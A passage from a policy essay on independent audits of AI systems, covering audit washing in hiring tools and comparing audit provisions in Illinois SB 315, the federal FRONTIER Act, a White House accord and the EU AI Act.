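Access rights help an auditor find a problem, but they may be most valuable later, when the auditor needs to check a promised repair and the company would rather avoid the check. Facebook said it would stop discriminating in how it showed job and housing ads, but repeated audits revealed that it had not. Civil rights groups got access to study the ad system only through a legal settlement, which is a slow and expensive route.

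NIST's facial recognition test is a cheaper arrangement. Companies run their own models through a standard interface and keep control of them. Raji and colleagues consider auditors' lack of access the most serious weakness of AI auditing. They add that their proposals may depend on each other, like the reforms in Gujarat, since access may matter only when the auditor is independent.

Nearly all of these institutions improve the information that people with power get, but none of them makes those people use it. An oversight board can punish a bad auditor but not a company that does badly in an audit. A court can order a company to change, and a city council could set a maximum gap between groups, though New York's did not. Without such an order or limit, any consequence depends on embarrassing the company. This worked on IBM and Microsoft, but it may not work on a company that sells to employers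 and that few applicants have heard of.

### False reassurance

Critics of auditing argue that a weak audit can be harmful, not just ineffective, because it lets a company present a bad product as a certified one. Gerchick and colleagues cite other scholars who call this "audit washing". HireVue and Clearview AI used narrow audit results to advertise products that critics opposed for other reasons.

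The charge holds when readers think an audit shows more than it does. Under Local Law 144, an employer whose tool selects women at half the rate of men can comply by publishing that fact. But when the law took effect, news outlets reported that companies would have to prove that their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist". An applicant who sees the words "independent bias audit" on a careers page is unlikely to know that the law requires no such proof. The law also doesn't require audits to cover disability or age.

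When companies decide which audit results people see, employers with fair tools also lose out, because their good results do little to reassure anyone. Raji and colleagues suggest that if the company picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and doesn't have to do much about the findings, the audit may be no better than an internal one. That seems right about its value as a check, but such an audit may mislead people more than an internal one would, because an outside firm's name is on the report.

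A third danger is that audits replace stronger measures. If a city council believes that yearly audits have dealt with biased hiring software, it has less reason to set limits on the bias or to fund inspectors. This is hard to prove, since nobody knows what New York would have done without Local Law 144.

The charge is much weaker against *Gender Shades*. The companies had not paid for it, could not stop it and got no certificate from it. The researchers named the companies when they published the worst results, and a second test showed which repairs had worked. Microsoft could still have advertised its 0.5% error rate as proof that its product was fair, and a careless reader might have believed it, but anyone could have used the published method to dispute the claim.

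Even a poor audit may be better than none if it publishes figures that other people can examine, and not just the word "passed". Gerchick and colleagues could show how much missing data mattered only because the law had forced some employers to publish numbers. The comptroller could catch the city's mistakes because 32 audits were available to review again.

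## Laws and pledges that require audits

METR had no legal right to check how Anthropic divided its computing power. No American law now in force requires a frontier developer to hire an outside auditor. Illinois will require it from January 2028, a bill in Congress would require it nationally, and six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors by December 31, 2026. The European Union has a voluntary code for outside testing, backed by compulsory powers.

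The federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, has two columns in the table because it would create two examinations, a yearly compliance audit and a continuing assessment by an independent verification organization (IVO). Under this bill, an IVO is a private auditor with a federal license.

| | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | White House accord | EU AI Act and code of practice |
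|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law; audits from 2028 | Bill | Bill | Voluntary pledge | Act binding, code voluntary |
| Who picks and pays the auditor | Developer | Developer | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Developer | Developer under the code; the Commission can appoint its own experts |
| Access | Necessary materials | Necessary materials, records, staff and systems | The same, unredacted and on request | Not specified | "Appropriate" under the code; the Commission can demand access to the model |
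| What the auditor tests | Compliance with the act and the developer's own framework | Compliance with the developer's own framework, which must meet a federal minimum | Whether the framework and safeguards are adequate | Whether controls work as intended | The model's risks |
| Who gets the full report | Developer | Developer and, it seems, the Commerce Department | Developer and Commerce Department, at the same time | A committee of the company's board | Developer; the EU's AI Office gets available reports |
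| What can follow a bad result | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million, for violations | Fines of up to $1 million per violation per day | A written response, or an emergency order if catastrophe is imminent | No stated penalty | Orders to fix, restrict or withdraw a model; fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover |

### Illinois

The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 in May 2026 (LegiScan, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. The law made Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California and New York already had similar transparency laws, and DLA Piper (2026) identifies the audit clause as the main difference.

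The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks, which the act defines as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion in property. The act lets each company set its own risk thresholds, but the framework must describe how the company sets them, secures its unreleased weights and handles risks from using its models internally, among other things.

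Once a year, an outside auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act and its own framework. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. In the incentive model, these rules remove the crudest form of bribery but leave *q* and *F* in place, since a developer that dislikes an audit can still hire someone else next year. The rules also don't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether free use of a company's models, which METR accepts, would count.

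The developer must give the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it has published. It may forbid copying and note-taking, and require the auditor to read everything on its premises. The clause does not mention interviews, computer systems or models. An auditor could argue that checking compliance is impossible without them, but a reluctant developer could dispute this.

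The auditor's report must state whether the developer "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, assess internal controls and describe the methods used. Within 30 days the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If those officials ask for the report, the act still entitles them only to the redacted version. (It also exempts any unredacted copy in their possession from public-records requests, so legislators evidently thought officials might sometimes obtain one.)

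The act doesn't penalize a developer for an unfavorable audit in itself. But a developer that fails to follow its own framework breaks the law, so the auditor's list of deviations could give the attorney general a case. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company the act covers, and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue under the act. The fines apply only to developers, so an auditor that approves a noncompliant developer risks its reputation and any liability under general law.

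The act may also raise *p*, the chance of exposure, by protecting whistleblowers. Employees who handle the risk of serious safety incidents can report violations to the attorney general, and their employer is barred from retaliating. One of them might know that the company had misled its auditor.

Developers' duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor both begin on January 1, 2028. The act sets no deadline for finishing the first audit, so the public may not see a report until late 2028 or 2029.

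California's legislature has also considered ways to build a market for AI auditors. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let developers seek certification from state-approved private bodies and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have made auditors enroll with the state before doing audits required by state law, and would have let the public report auditors' misconduct. Neither these bills nor Virginia's HB 797, a measure on IVOs, had made audits of frontier developers mandatory before Illinois acted.

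### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), or H.R. 9925, is a bipartisan bill that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced on July 23. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that its sponsors drew the bill from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act.

Its yearly audit would apply to "large" frontier developers, those that over three years had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The clause repeats much of the Illinois wording, with some useful additions. Auditors would get timely access to records, staff and systems. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a developer could no longer pass the audit by keeping very weak promises. Fines would accumulate daily, so a single violation lasting a month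 could cost about $30 million.

The bill is less clear about who would see the full compliance report. One clause gives officials only a redacted copy, even on request. Another requires any developer that redacts a publication to send the Under Secretary an unredacted version. Together, these clauses seem to give the Under Secretary the full report, but a developer's lawyers might read them differently.

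#### Licensed verifiers for the largest companies

Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years would also have to retain an IVO. The Under Secretary would license IVOs after reviewing their methods, staff and independence from the AI industry. An IVO could lose its license for misleading the government, failing to follow its approved plan or using methods that had become obsolete. It could also lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to be unacceptably risky, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

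That last rule gives an IVO a strong reason to report faults. In the incentive model, the license becomes part of *L*, since an IVO that hides a fault to keep one client could lose all of them. But the developer would still choose its IVO, and the rule's effect depends on how willing the Under Secretary is to revoke licenses.

The IVO would judge whether the company's framework, governance and safeguards are adequate. The reporting cycle would work like this:

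1. At least every six months, the IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done, or plans to do, about the recommended fixes.
3. Within seven more days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary with the IVO's opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

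Simultaneous delivery would prevent a developer from withholding a bad report or negotiating its wording after the IVO has finished it. By contrast, METR needed OpenAI's approval before publishing its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. But the bill does not stop an IVO from showing its client a draft, so the regulations would need to cover that.

The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate an earlier finding. This resembles the re-checks in Gujarat, and the wording seems to allow a different IVO to do the work. If officials chose some of these assessments at random, IVOs would have to consider that any of their findings might be re-checked.

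#### When an IVO finds a problem

If an IVO decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would usually last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed after a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison.

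This is much closer to Bovens's idea of accountability than anything in Illinois. But the power covers only imminent danger, and most unfavorable reports will describe less serious problems.

Suppose an IVO finds that a company's monitoring would miss half of a certain kind of attack, and recommends a fix. The company must respond, and the IVO must give its opinion of the response. The IVO section fines developers that refuse access, fail to report or misrepresent what they are doing, but it does not directly fine a company that openly declines the fix. The bill calls for regulations on when corrective action is mandatory, so the Under Secretary might close this gap, but Congress could close it more reliably.

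The adequacy standard is also difficult to apply. A company passes if its model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If an IVO values the benefits at $200 billion and the damage from the worst accident at $10 trillion, the company passes when the chance of that accident is below 2%. Two IVOs that agreed on those values but estimated the chance at 1% and 3% would reach opposite decisions, and nobody has a method for settling such a disagreement. The standard would also let a model with twice the benefits carry twice the risk, even if the benefits and the risk fall on different people.

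#### Where the bill stands

In early September, the FRONTIER Act was still in the two House committees that received it in July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). At the end of September, Congress was at an impasse and President Trump still opposed federal legislation (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

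### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a two-page accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors to receive the reports. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

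The accord had no dates until December. The six companies have now agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By January 31 they should have minimum internal standards for their technical controls, and they aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. They have set no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could hire one on December 31 and hold its board committee meeting a month later, before the auditor had found anything.

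Under the accord, as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), auditors assess whether the controls are "operating as intended". The company decides what its controls are intended to do, so a filter designed to catch only half of all requests for help with a cyberattack is operating as intended if it catches half.

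Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. A company that misses the December deadline faces embarrassment and perhaps the administration's displeasure. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, objected to placing "so much faith in self-policing". They add that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. The deadline may change little for Anthropic, which had already named its outside evaluators.

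Still, if all six companies hire auditors this month, the accord could let people compare the contracts, which Illinois can't do before 2028. If a company won't publish its contract, people can at least ask why. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the accord "a start", and its text leaves open the possibility that Congress might later write the steps into law. That would be easier after a year of experience with the audits, provided the auditors are free to describe it.

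### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies stricter rules to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Developers must evaluate these models and reduce the risks, but the act does not require them to use outsiders. Developers that sign the safety chapter of the code of practice also agree to have independent external evaluators test the models. They can skip this step if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if they search for qualified evaluators and can't find any.

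Meta refused to sign the code. A company that doesn't sign makes no promise to use outsiders, but it still has to show the EU's AI Office by other means that it complies with the act.

The Commission can evaluate a company's model itself or appoint independent experts to do so if the company's documents don't establish whether it complies, or if officials want to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. Since August 2026, it has also been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

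Experts appointed by the Commission don't depend on the developer for their next job, which reduces *q* much as random assignment did in Gujarat. But the Commission investigates when it has a reason to, whereas the Digital Services Act requires large platforms to undergo yearly audits. A fault that nobody suspects could therefore go unexamined, except by evaluators the developer has chosen.

### Are there enough auditors?

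The field has about 13 months left to build the necessary expertise before the Illinois start date. When the bill passed, MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimated that it would have about a year and a half.

METR's assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks, which gives a rough idea of the labor audits require. If six companies each needed ten examinations of that depth a year, the work would occupy about 36 full-time people, and repeating all ten every six months would take about 72. Those are small numbers, but the auditors would need to understand frontier models well, and developers can usually pay such people more than audit organizations can.

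Supporters of an early mandate argue that audit firms won't train specialists until somebody has to buy audits. Skeptics reply that, in a shortage, the work will go to firms with staff and well-known names whether or not they know the subject. The Illinois clause allows for this, since an auditor can qualify through experience hiring or contracting with experts in frontier safety. The clause also refers to "generally accepted auditing standards", which in the United States usually means the standards for financial audits. The large accounting firms know those standards well, but the standards don't cover how to test whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

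To allow for the shortage, the FRONTIER Act would not require companies to retain an IVO until one year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with capacity to take them on. IVOs could hire specialist subcontractors, and a government watchdog would report each year on the state of the market. This approach is sensible if the Under Secretary wants the system to work, but one who doesn't could delay it indefinitely by rejecting every applicant as unqualified.

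### Compliance or adequacy

A compliance audit is easier to perform and check, because a second auditor can look for the same dated test results without deciding how dangerous the model is.

Auditing a company against its own framework rewards vague promises. A developer that promises to test every new model and misses one in ten has broken its framework, while one that promises only to "consider" testing may comply without ever testing anything. Illinois makes this worse by fining companies that break their own frameworks, so a cautious lawyer would advise promising less. Because the frameworks are public, criticism might discourage the vaguest wording, but a company doesn't need a good framework to pass the audit.

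An adequacy assessment addresses the real concern but relies on the assessor's judgment. Cotra's objection to talk of "auditing" applies here. Because there is no settled method, assessors might disagree, and developers would have a reason to pick the most lenient one. Detailed rules would make the results more consistent but could bring back box-ticking, as Raji and colleagues warn.

The FRONTIER Act's combination of compliance audits and adequacy reports looks better than either alone. The compliance audit would catch broken promises, federal minimums would make the promises meaningful, and the IVO could object when a company kept every promise but still ran too much risk. The adequacy reports should also state how deeply the IVO examined the company, perhaps using AI Assurance Levels.

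### Auditors' immunity

A licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over losses from a catastrophic risk in a model it had assessed, except for willful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury. Victims would need clear and convincing evidence, and they could not win if the IVO had followed its legal duties and the Under Secretary's guidance.

The case for immunity is that no auditor could pay for a disaster on this scale. Suppose a verified model has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage for which a court would blame the IVO. A firm able to pay would lose an average of $100,000 a year. A non-profit with $2 million could lose only that $2 million, or an average of $200 a year. Liability would give the non-profit very little financial reason to work harder, but the prospect of ruin might still keep it from doing audits. The developer seems better to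 sue because it built the model and earned money from it, and the IVO's immunity doesn't protect the developer.

An argument against immunity is that lawsuits not only compensate victims but also force companies to hand over documents, and can expose an audit that regulators would rather not reopen. With immunity, a dishonest IVO mainly has to fear the Under Secretary, who licensed it and may be embarrassed to admit a mistake. The FRONTIER Act forbids IVOs from knowingly making misrepresentations, but the civil fines in that section apply to developers.

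Protecting honest auditors from financial ruin is reasonable, but the bill also protects some who deceive deliberately. If a model carried out a cyberattack that destroyed $5 billion in property and injured nobody, the victims could not sue the IVO even if it had knowingly hidden the danger. Capping damages for honest mistakes, with no protection for deliberate deception, would address the concern about recruitment while weakening accountability less.

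### Who may read the report

Developers have good reasons to redact findings that would help attackers or rivals. Illinois allows redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, or to comply with other laws. The FRONTIER Act adds the protection of a company's "risk-prevention mechanisms" as a ground for redaction, which is very broad because the auditor's job is to examine those mechanisms.

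Both texts require the developer to describe the kind of material it removed and justify the removal. This helps, but readers still can't tell whether "details of a safeguard" means a password or a serious failure. The public will have to accept some of this uncertainty, but officials who enforce the law should be able to see what was removed. The two texts differ most on this point. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary and the attorney general could read the full IVO report and its supporting materials, and could challenge redactions in the public version that seemed too broad. In Illinois, the attorney general receives a report that the developer has already redacted.

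The Illinois act has developers send a state agency confidential summaries of risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. If the state can protect those, it can probably protect one audit report a year, or send someone to read it on the developer's premises. The concern that a state agency is an easier target for spies than a developer's own servers therefore seems a weak defense of the Illinois rule.

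### One national rule or several state ones

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits of those risks, or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. States could still regulate employers and others who use AI, so New York City's hiring audits would probably survive. State attorneys general could opt in to receive federal reports and sue for federal penalties.

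Obernolte and Franklin want their bill to prevent a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A frontier model is the same product in every state, so separate state audits would waste scarce auditors on nearly identical questions. Only the federal government is well placed to handle classified evidence or to stop a dangerous model everywhere at once.

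The argument for state laws is that Illinois passed an audit requirement with almost no opposition, while Congress has debated AI without passing one. The federal bill then borrowed much of the Illinois law's wording, which suggests that state experiments are useful to Congress too. If the Illinois audits turn out to be superficial, other legislatures can learn from the failure, whereas a flaw in a national rule would affect every state at once.

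The bill does not delay its ban on state laws, but it gives developers a year before their federal framework and audit duties begin, so existing state protections could disappear before the federal ones start. Some companies might also avoid audits altogether. A developer with $600 million in revenue last year and $500 million in AI spending over three years could fall under the Illinois audit rule but below the federal spending threshold. Preemption would free it from the state audit without requiring a federal one.

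Illinois law already provides a way to avoid duplicate audits. A developer may comply by following a federal rule instead, if the state finds that rule at least substantially equivalent and it includes independent audits. A developer that breaks the federal rule then also violates the Illinois law. Companies would need only one audit, and the Illinois requirement would still apply if Congress passed a weaker rule or later repealed an equivalent one.
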